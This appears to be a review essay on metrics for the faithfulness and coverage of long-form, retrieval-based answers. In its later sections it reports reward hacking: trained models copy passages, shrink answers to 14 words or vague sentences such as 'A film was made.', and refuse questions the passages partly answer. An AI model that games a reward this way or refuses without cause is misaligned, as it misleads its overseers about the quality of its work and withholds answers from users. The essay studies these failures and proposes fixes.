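In Portuguese, Grok was the most precise model, but it covered only 0.46 of the facts and came last by F1. Both margins were tiny, with Grok 0.001 ahead of GPT-5.5 on precision and 0.009 behind Gemini on F1. The result for Claude is more convincing. Claude was the least precise model in Portuguese but covered far more of the facts than any other, so it led by a wide margin on F1. It was also the least precise model and first by F1 in Spanish.

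The reversal depends on the language. In English, Grok covered 84% of the facts and ranked first by F1, while Claude was the most precise and ranked second. This comparison is uneven because a content filter blocked 71 of the 207 cases for Grok and DeepSeek but not for the others. Small models that Santillana fine-tuned for the task scored higher than both Grok and Claude, at about 0.98, by reproducing the templates they had learned from.

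To test whether the models left facts out because nobody had asked for them, Santillana told five of the models, in English, to state every fact that the data supported. Mean coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two models improved. Most of the fall came from Grok, which dropped from 0.84 to 0.27. The average for the other four hardly changed, from about 0.55 to 0.52. Asking for completeness evidently did not stop the models from omitting facts, but one model's drop is weak evidence that it usually lowers coverage.

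The collapse in Grok's coverage could be a scoring error. Earlier in the study, failed calls to the claim extractor had counted as zero coverage, which briefly reversed a ranking until Santillana rescored the answers. Such failures could also explain why Grok's precision stayed at 0.88 while its coverage fell.

A second test used weather forecasts, with 150 records in each language and five of the models. Grok was the most precise in all three languages but covered only about half of the facts, and its F1 score was never the highest or the lowest. Santillana attributes the milder effect to the records, which contain few facts to leave out.

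The study has one author and covers two narrow domains where the facts are mostly numbers, names and categories. No human judges validated the metric, though its scores correlated at 0.55 with those of a GPT-5.5 judge on 120 explanations. The list of facts is complete only for the kinds that the rules can derive. One explanation named Verstappen as a driver's teammate and mentioned a title fight, neither of which was in the data, but it received perfect precision because the extractor had no category for such claims.

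### What experts find missing

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, experts in seven fields chose between pairs of answers and explained each choice in a paragraph. Xu and colleagues analysed 50 of these explanations, along with 50 from the crowd workers who had compared WebGPT's answers. Completeness was a deciding factor in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowd workers'. The experts mentioned factuality in 36 explanations and the crowd workers in 20. In both groups, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to understand, which no faithfulness metric measures.

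The two groups judged different questions, and the experts wrote roughly three times as much, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. But some omissions do take expertise to notice. One question asked why people go bald on the top of the head and not at the sides. The first answer discussed a hormone and environmental factors, while the second gave a single hormonal theory. The expert preferred the first but noted that both omitted genetics, a major cause. A metric that checks only the claims in an answer can't detect such an omission.

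Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) studied such faults more systematically in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Long-form Question Answering*. Their dataset, HaluQuestQA, has 698 questions from the same Reddit forum as ELI5, each with one answer by a person and one by GPT-4. Experts marked the errors in each answer. An answer's scores for factuality, relevance and completeness were the shares of its sentences without that type of error. Human and GPT-4 answers both scored high on factuality and relevance but low on completeness.

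The researchers collected 509 examples with completeness errors. If each comes from a different answer, about 36% of the 1,396 answers were incomplete. In one example, the question asked for the pros and cons of taking out a mortgage and of paying cash for a house. The expert noted that the answer gave the advantages of both but left out the disadvantages. Every sentence in such an answer could still be supported.

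The 36% probably overstates how often a list of facts would reveal a gap, because the experts also counted unexplained terms, missing examples and claims without enough justification. They also often disagreed about which answer was better, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36.

Finding these errors automatically is hard. Sachdeva and colleagues trained a language model with 13 billion parameters to mark incomplete sentences, and its marks were identical to the experts' marks 37% of the time, compared with 25% for GPT-3.5 without training for the task. The test set had only about 50 answers. The figures may also be low because missing information has no obvious position in an answer, and some experts marked the whole answer as incomplete.

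### Refusals and answers without claims

The most cautious answer makes no claims. Its precision is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, so whoever builds the metric has to decide how to score it. Suppose a system answers five of ten questions with a precision of 0.8 and declines the rest. Its average precision is 0.9 if refusals count as fully correct, 0.8 if they are left out, and 0.4 if they count as zero.

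In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) count a long answer as correct only if all its claims are correct, so a refusal, which makes no claims, also counts as correct. After they trained the small model Qwen3-4B to hallucinate less, its accuracy on 100 biography requests from FActScore rose from 5% to 44%. But the trained model refused about 30% of the requests. Of the roughly 70 requests it answered, it got about 14 fully correct, or 20%. That is still much better than 5%, but refusals could account for up to 30 of the 39 points gained. The answers also became much shorter.

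RAGAS, as described earlier, can err in the opposite direction by penalizing a refusal. Neither approach accounts for whether the passages contain an answer. The bread passage explains why dough rises, so refusing to answer that question is a failure, but it gives no rising time, so refusing to say how long dough takes to rise is correct. Coverage cannot score the second refusal, because there are no relevant facts to list and the formula again gives 0 ÷ 0. Scoring refusals fairly therefore requires knowing which questions the passages can answer.

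### Documents built from known facts

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, filled a database with facts about a simulated world, then used templates to turn them into documents. Because the facts were known in advance, a program could generate questions and score the responses without human labels or a language-model judge. Some questions asked for facts in the documents. Others asked about things that did not exist or details that a document left out, so the right response was to decline to answer.

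Roig scored models separately on finding facts and on avoiding fabrication, and models that do equally well on the first can differ widely on the second. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air each found about 90% of the facts they were asked for in a single document. On questions with no answer, Llama made something up 49.5% of the time and GLM 3.4%. The two models would have looked nearly equal on a test with only answerable questions. Both scores are also needed to identify a system that declines every question, since it would never fabricate but would find none of the facts.

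Of the 35 open models that Roig tested with about 32,000 tokens of documents, only seven fabricated answers to fewer than 10% of the unanswerable questions, even at each model's best setting. The median rate was about 25%. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, a company that sells AI products. The tests cover only English and leave out commercial models such as GPT and Claude. Automatic scoring probably works best for definite answers, such as names and totals. For an explanation in several paragraphs, a checker would still have to match the sentences to the facts.

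### Estimating coverage for open questions

Real passages rarely come with a database behind them, so evaluators have to estimate coverage. The simplest method is F1 at K, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. It replaces the list of relevant facts with a target number, K:

coverage at K = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, describe K as the median number of claims that a group of models produced. They call such targets brittle because the right number of facts depends on the question and how much detail the user wants. If newer models wrote longer answers, K would rise, and an unchanged answer would lose coverage. F1 at K also gives every supported claim the same credit. With K set to 3, an answer could reach full coverage by stating that yeast eats sugar, gives off a gas, and gives off only one gas, without explaining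 why dough rises.

Jafari and colleagues instead build a list of facts for each question. They retrieve documents, have a language model extract the facts, and have a judge rate each one for its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. They then calculate a weighted score:

weighted coverage = total importance of the facts stated ÷ total importance of all the facts

In the bread example, suppose the judge gives a weight of 0.25 to the fact that yeast eats sugar, 0.75 to the fact that it releases carbon dioxide and 1 to the fact that the gas makes the dough rise. The weighted coverage of "Yeast eats the sugar in dough" is then 0.25 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.13, compared with 0.33 when all three facts count equally.

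Without weights, all six older models tested had lower coverage than precision on biographies and on varied writing requests. On LongFact, which covers 38 topics, coverage was higher than precision for three of the six. These results depend heavily on what the retriever found. On biographies, the documents supported only 6% to 14% of the models' claims, and most of the rest were neither supported nor contradicted. Documents with so little information may also yield a poor list of relevant facts.

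Even with a good list of reference facts, a person or a model must decide which ones an answer covers. In *LongRecall*, Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025) split the answer into facts, find those most similar to each reference fact, and ask a language model whether they entail it. They measured the method's accuracy against labels from another language model, which had agreed closely with human annotators. When the answers were lists of names with supporting details, the better version of the method had an F1 of about 0.9. On paragraphs answering experts' questions, it had an F1 of 0.55 and missed 56% of the facts that the answers covered, so it would make many complete answers look incomplete. Asking a model to make the whole comparison in one prompt was worse, with an F1 of 0.42.

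Relevance is easier to check because this requires only the question and the answer. Some metrics estimate how probable the question is given the answer, assuming that a relevant answer makes its question easy to guess. In tests by Xu and colleagues, metrics of this general kind picked the answer people preferred between 49% and 63% of the time. A prompted judge can assess relevance more directly, as in FACTS Grounding. A relevance check has to accompany a faithfulness score because an answer can be relevant but false, such as "Oxygen makes the dough rise."

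### When the evidence is wrong

Measuring coverage does not reveal the oxygen error either. If the list of relevant facts comes from the misprinted passage, the answer "Oxygen makes the dough rise" has a precision, coverage and F1 of 1, while the correct answer, carbon dioxide, scores 0 on all three.

The question can also introduce an error. Sachdeva and colleagues found that about 40% of the technology and economics questions in HaluQuestQA contained a misconception. One question asked how prisoners become so muscular "with terrible nutrition," but the expert pointed out that not all prison food is bad. A retriever that searches for text similar to such a question may return passages that contain the same assumption, and a faithful answer would then repeat it.

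Detecting these errors requires information from outside the passages, such as PlainQAFact's medical reference books. An evaluator can also plant errors, as Fadeeva and colleagues did, and count how many answers repeat them. Documents built from a database of known facts would make this easier, because the evaluator could change a fact in a document and keep the original in the database. The evaluator would still have to decide what counts as a good response. Repeating the error is consistent with instructions to use only the passages, but a system meant to inform the public should question it.

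## What happens when systems are tuned to raise the score

Most of the answers discussed so far came from systems that weren't tuned on a faithfulness metric. But a developer can sample ten answers and keep the one with the highest score, or use the score as the reward when training a model. Both methods favour answers with high scores, including those whose scores are high because of errors in the metric.

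### Searching for the highest-scoring text

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, start from the observation that a text generator has two parts. One is a function that scores a possible output for a given input, and the other is a procedure that searches for an output with a high score. A reference-free metric is also a function of an input and an output, so it can take the place of the generator's own scoring function:

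best text for source x = the text y that gives the highest M(x, y)

For any question, some possible text would get the metric's highest score. Nobody can check every possible text, but an approximate search may get close to that one. ROUGE can't be used to guide this search for a new question, because it needs a human-written reference and a new question has none. The highest-scoring text need not be the best by any other standard, and a system that writes a better one will get a lower score.

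For example, the translation metric Prism-src scores a translation by the probability that a translation model assigns to it. One German sentence says that a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover, and the word for hangover, "Kater," also means tomcat. The search for a high-scoring translation produced "he has only one powerful cat," which scored −0.4. The correct human translation scored lower, at −1.6.

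Deutsch and colleagues built summaries to score well on QuestEval, a question-based metric. They added one article sentence at a time, always choosing the one that raised the score most, until the summary reached a set length. They compared their summaries with summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles by 16 systems in one dataset and 25 in another. In both, their summaries had the highest QuestEval scores. In the larger dataset, REALSumm, they were among the worst by ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with a human summary. Nearly all the systems also scored higher on QuestEval than the human summaries.

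ROUGE-2 is a weak substitute for human judges, as Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge, so the low scores don't prove that the greedy summaries were bad. The result for human summaries may reflect the fact that people sometimes add facts the article lacks, which a faithfulness metric should penalize. Deutsch and colleagues suspect another cause, which is that QuestEval and the summarization systems may have learned the same patterns. QuestEval decides which questions matter using a model trained on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, and the systems learned from the same data.

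They also treated the greedy summaries as references and measured how closely each system's summaries matched them. These similarity scores had an average correlation of 0.88 with the systems' QuestEval scores, so scoring a system with QuestEval was close to measuring how much its summaries resembled a set of extracts that may not be very good.

### How far this applies to QAFactEval

Deutsch and colleagues did not test QAFactEval, but their argument applies to it because it uses only the text and the source. High scores should be even easier to find with QAFactEval than with QuestEval, which also generates questions from the source and so requires some coverage for a good score. Fabbri and colleagues left this step out of QAFactEval because it may mix relevance into a measure of consistency. This makes QAFactEval a purer measure of faithfulness, but it also lets one short copied sentence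 get a perfect score, whatever it omits.

In a long answer, a copied sentence doesn't have to be relevant to score well, since QAFactEval doesn't take the user's question into account. Some copied sentences would score lower because of the metric's errors, like the nearly copied sentence about Twisted Sister's last tour, but a search for high scores would not select them.

QAFactEval gives every question equal weight, so the suspected cause of QuestEval's bias against human summaries does not apply to it. Human answers could still score lower than machine answers, as they did when Chen and colleagues used an entailment model, probably because people add more from their own knowledge.

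### Why copying pays

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a faithfulness score is used as a training reward for long answers. Their reward is the share of an answer's sentences that a checker classifies as supported by the passages. The checker is a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, not a question-based metric.

They call a sentence copied if at least half its words fall within runs of five or more words taken from the passages. All other sentences are "authored," meaning that the model wrote them itself. Suppose an answer has *n* sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored. If the checker supports a share s_c of the copied sentences and s_a of the authored ones, the reward is

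R = (n_c × s_c + n_a × s_a) ÷ n

Writing ρ for the copied share, n_c ÷ n, gives

R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

If copied sentences are supported more often than authored ones, the reward rises with every sentence that the model copies instead of writing.

Human labels show that the gap is real. In RAGTruth, 12.2% of authored sentences contained unsupported material, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. (A copied sentence can still be wrong because up to half its words may be new.) These rates give s_a = 0.878 and s_c = 0.981. For an answer of ten sentences, the expected reward would be:

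| Copied sentences | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.878 + 0.2 × 0.103 | 0.899 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.878 + 0.8 × 0.103 | 0.960 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.878 + 1.0 × 0.103 | 0.981 |

Copying six more sentences raises the reward by 0.06 without making the model's own writing any more reliable. To gain as much while still copying only two sentences, the model would have to cut its error rate on the sentences it writes itself from 12.2% to about 4.5%, which is much harder to learn than copying.

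The checker used for the reward shows the same gap. On the ambiguous questions in ASQA, it rejected 15.3% of the sentences that the open model Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. Exactly how copying is defined doesn't seem to matter much. Pham and colleagues sorted the sentences the model wrote itself by their similarity to the nearest passage sentence, and the checker accepted 75% of the least similar third and 91% of the most similar third, so close paraphrases get part of the same advantage.

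### Training on the score

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each question (eight here) and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The prompt told the model to write a complete answer in its own words, but the reward didn't enforce this.

The table shows the results on ASQA. "Empty" sentences are authored sentences the checker would accept given only the question, such as "The song was released" for a question about a song. Exact match is the share of ASQA's known short answers that appear in the response, so it roughly measures correctness and coverage.

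| Training | Reward | Words copied (%) | Length in words | Empty sentences (%) | Refusals (%) | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| Reward, with a penalty for drift | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| The same, plus a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
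| Preference pairs | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |

When trained on the reward alone, the model reached a nearly perfect score by giving very short answers, 81% of which contained no authored sentence. Its measured faithfulness rose sharply, but it gave many fewer of the known answers.

This is the most dramatic result, but it comes from training without the KL penalty that developers normally add, which grows as the model drifts away from its original behaviour. With the penalty, the amount of copying hardly changed and exact match fell by less than 4 points, but refusals more than doubled, and the answers were shorter and contained more empty sentences. A realistic training run may therefore do damage that is less obvious than the collapse to 14 words.

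The penalty for copying reduced copying, but the model then refused to answer 64.5% of the questions, typically by stating that the passages did not contain the answer. These refusals would not have scored well if the checker had treated such statements as unsupported. The mean score was 92.0, so even if every other answer had earned the full reward, the refusals must have averaged at least (92.0 − 35.5) ÷ 64.5 = 88%.

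Many of these refusals were unjustified. Across all the models and datasets in the study, when a model trained with the copying penalty refused, a language-model judge found that the passages at least partly answered the question 47% of the time.

The last row of the table describes a different method, DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher reward. DPO also increased copying. When Pham and colleagues chose pairs in which both answers copied about equally, copying still rose, but only from 38.8% to 44.9%.

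A model can also exploit the reward by writing vague sentences instead of copying. When the smaller Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the reward alone, the share of copied words fell to 4.6%, and the model learned to write sentences such as "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward was 99.8 and its exact match was 0.5.

### Crediting what the model writes itself

The proposed repair, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes both the reward and the way GRPO uses it. A sentence has to pass three tests to earn credit:

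1. Less than half of it is copied.
2. The checker does not consider it supported by the question alone.
3. The checker does consider it supported by the passages.

A sentence that fails any test gets 0. One that passes all three gets a credit between 0 and 1 that depends on the checker's confidence. With the threshold of 0.5 that Pham and colleagues used, the formula reduces to

credit = 1 + log₂ p

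where p is the checker's probability that the passages support the sentence. A probability of 0.6 earns 0.26 and a probability of 0.9 earns 0.85, so a borderline sentence is worth much less than a clear one.

ASC then compares sentences instead of whole answers. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence the same adjustment as the answer that contains it. For example, answers A and B might each have three sentences. All three in A are supported, but one is copied. B has two supported sentences that aren't copied and one unsupported sentence. The rewards are 1 for A and 0.67 for B. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives A an adjustment of +1 and B an adjustment of −1.

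If none of the sentences is empty and the checker is certain about each one, ASC gives the four supported authored sentences a credit of 1 and the other two 0. The mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation 0.47, which leads to these adjustments:

| Sentence | Ordinary GRPO | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| A: copied | +1 | −1.41 |
| A: two supported, authored | +1 | +0.71 |
| B: two supported, authored | −1 | +0.71 |
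| B: unsupported | −1 | −1.41 |

Ordinary GRPO makes the copied sentence more likely and the two good sentences in answer B less likely. ASC corrects both problems, but it penalizes an accurate quotation as much as invented content.

Pham and colleagues trained four models on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth, then tested them on those two datasets and three others. For two of the models, the table shows the percentage of authored sentences that the judge model, Gemma-4-31B, labeled unsupported.

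| | ASQA | RAGTruth | ClapNQ | ELI5 | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, original | 5.1 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ASC | 4.0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 11.7 | 8.5 | 14.0 | 27.9 | 27.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASC | 6.0 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 17.4 | 19.9 |

The error rate fell in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, by a median of 38%, and the drop was statistically significant in 14. The number of supported authored sentences per answer rose by a median of 46%, so the models did not lower their error rates by writing less.

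Other rewards sometimes produced lower error rates than ASC, but at a cost. These are the averages for Qwen3.5-9B over the five datasets:

| Training | Authored sentences unsupported (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 2.2 | 28.1 | 4.9 |
| Reward, with a penalty for drift | 3.9 | 2.0 | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| The same, plus a penalty for copying | 0.9 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 79.7 |
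| Sentence-level reward without the first two tests | 3.1 | 2.2 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| ASC | 2.9 | 3.0 | 22.2 | 0.2 |

On error rate alone, the model that refused four out of five questions would rank first by a wide margin. For the other three models, the sentence-level reward gave a slightly lower average error rate than ASC, but with more copying and fewer supported authored sentences. Comparing sentences is therefore not enough to prevent copying. When Pham and colleagues removed only the copying test from ASC, copying by Qwen3.5-9B rose to 33.3%, more than before training.

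The exact error rates depend heavily on the judge's threshold. Gemma's probabilities were so extreme that a sentence counted as unsupported only if its probability of support was below about 3.5 in 10 billion. Pham and colleagues chose this cutoff using human labels, and it gave a balanced accuracy of 81% on a separate human-labeled set. A smaller version of MiniCheck, which they had not used in training, rejected far more of Qwen3.5-9B's authored sentences on ASQA than Gemma did, but the share it rejected also fell, from 17.7% to 12.1%.

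The best evidence comes from a human evaluation in which raters did not know which model had written each sentence. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they checked one sentence written by the original Llama-3.1-8B and one written by the ASC version. They found 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8% of the ASC model's.

It is less certain whether readers would notice a better answer. In 75 comparisons, human judges preferred the ASC answer 22 times and the original model's 12 times, and the rest were ties. That lead could be due to chance. Two language-model judges rated the ASC and original answers about equal, but they preferred none of the other trained models to the original and clearly preferred the original to most of them.

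ASC has its own weakness with refusals. When the original models refused, the passages usually did lack an answer. Models trained with ASC answered most of these questions anyway, and the judge usually preferred the refusal. The copying test looks only for matching words, so a close paraphrase passes. The trained models did not seem to exploit this, since they wrote fewer near-copies than the originals in 17 of the 20 combinations, but stronger models or models trained for longer might. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, and each competing method had only one training run per model. Nobody has tested the same repair with QAFactEval or another question-based metric as the reward.

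### When copying is what the reader wants

Some researchers train models to copy more, on the grounds that copied text is its own evidence. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that, among the six models in RAGTruth, those that copied more had fewer hallucinations. They then used 365 questions and passages to build examples for training models to prefer answers that copy heavily.

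On FaithEval, a test in which the passages contradict common knowledge, the tuned version of Llama-3-8B gave the passage's answer 92.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method. This shows that the model relies on the passages, which is harmful if they are wrong. But accuracy also improved with unaltered passages, rising from an average of 84.5% to 94.4% on the harder questions in a second test, so copying can evidently help a model find the right answer.

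These results don't contradict those of Pham and colleagues, because the two groups rewarded different things. Besides rewarding copying, Long and colleagues selected their training examples for relevance to the question and for fluency, and they added the correct answer to the preferred example when it was known. Even so, answers made only by reordering source sentences were less fluent than those a model had revised to copy more.

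There is some evidence that readers find copied answers less useful. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people judge answers from four search engines that cite web pages. Citation precision is the percentage of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Similarity measures word overlap between supported sentences and the text that supports them, so a high value suggests copying.

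| Search engine | Citation precision | Similarity to cited text | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5 | 44.1 | 4.34 |
| Perplexity | 72.7 | 22.3 | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0 | 30.0 | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6 | 28.6 | 4.62 |

Citation precision correlated negatively with perceived usefulness (−0.96) and positively with copying (0.80). Liu and colleagues suggest that copying made citations more precise and answers less useful. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution that were correctly cited but irrelevant.

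With only four systems, a correlation as strong as 0.80 would occur by chance about one time in five. This one depends entirely on Bing Chat, since the relationship between copying and precision is reversed among the other three. The differences in usefulness are also small. The study is therefore weak evidence that copying makes answers less useful.

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) provides a better test because it varies the amount of rewriting while keeping the source quotations the same. GPT-4 first answered each question mostly in quotations, then rewrote the answer more and more freely. People took more than 40% longer to check a sentence when the quotations were paraphrased. But they found the quoted answers less useful than versions that could condense the sources and draw conclusions from them. The quoted answers averaged 57 words and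 the condensed ones 33. Some quoted answers listed the relevant facts without stating the conclusion. One gave the nationalities of two film directors but didn't say whether they came from the same country, which was the question.

The right amount of copying therefore depends on the task. Worledge and colleagues recommend quotations for lawyers searching case documents, and paraphrased or condensed answers for explaining medical records to patients. A quotation can still mislead when taken out of context. One answer about Indian property law quoted a statement that was only an option in a multiple-choice question, but only 3 of the 1,383 citations in quoted answers had this kind of error.

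This is a good argument for marked quotations, but not for the copying that Pham and colleagues observed. Quotation marks and a citation tell the reader which words come from the source and where to check them. Training on a faithfulness score does not reward a model for adding either. Pham and colleagues suggest that an ordinary faithfulness reward is enough when an application needs verbatim quotation, but their results show it can also produce answers too short to be useful.

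### Diagnosis or ranking

Deutsch and colleagues advise researchers to use reference-free metrics to diagnose how systems behave, not to decide which system is better or to measure progress. They don't want researchers to abandon the metrics, because some qualities, including faithfulness, have to be judged against the source, and a human-written reference offers no obvious benefit for judging them. One suitable use is to flag outputs for a person to check, as translation companies can flag machine translations that may need editing.

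The advice is probably too strict for systems that nobody has tuned on the metric. QAFactEval ranked WebGPT, GPT-3.5 and Alpaca correctly when all three used the same documents. The advice is much better justified once tuning begins. Ranking the versions of Qwen3.5-9B by reward on ASQA would put the version with 14-word answers first and the original last, although the original had the highest exact match.

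Switching to a second checker for the final evaluation would not have solved this. The smaller version of MiniCheck was not used in training, yet it accepted 96.1% of the authored sentences in the 14-word answers, up from 82.5% before training. For the Llama model that wrote "A film was made.", it accepted 99.8%. Length, copying, refusals and exact match revealed the problem, and all four are easy to report beside a faithfulness score, although exact match requires questions with known answers.
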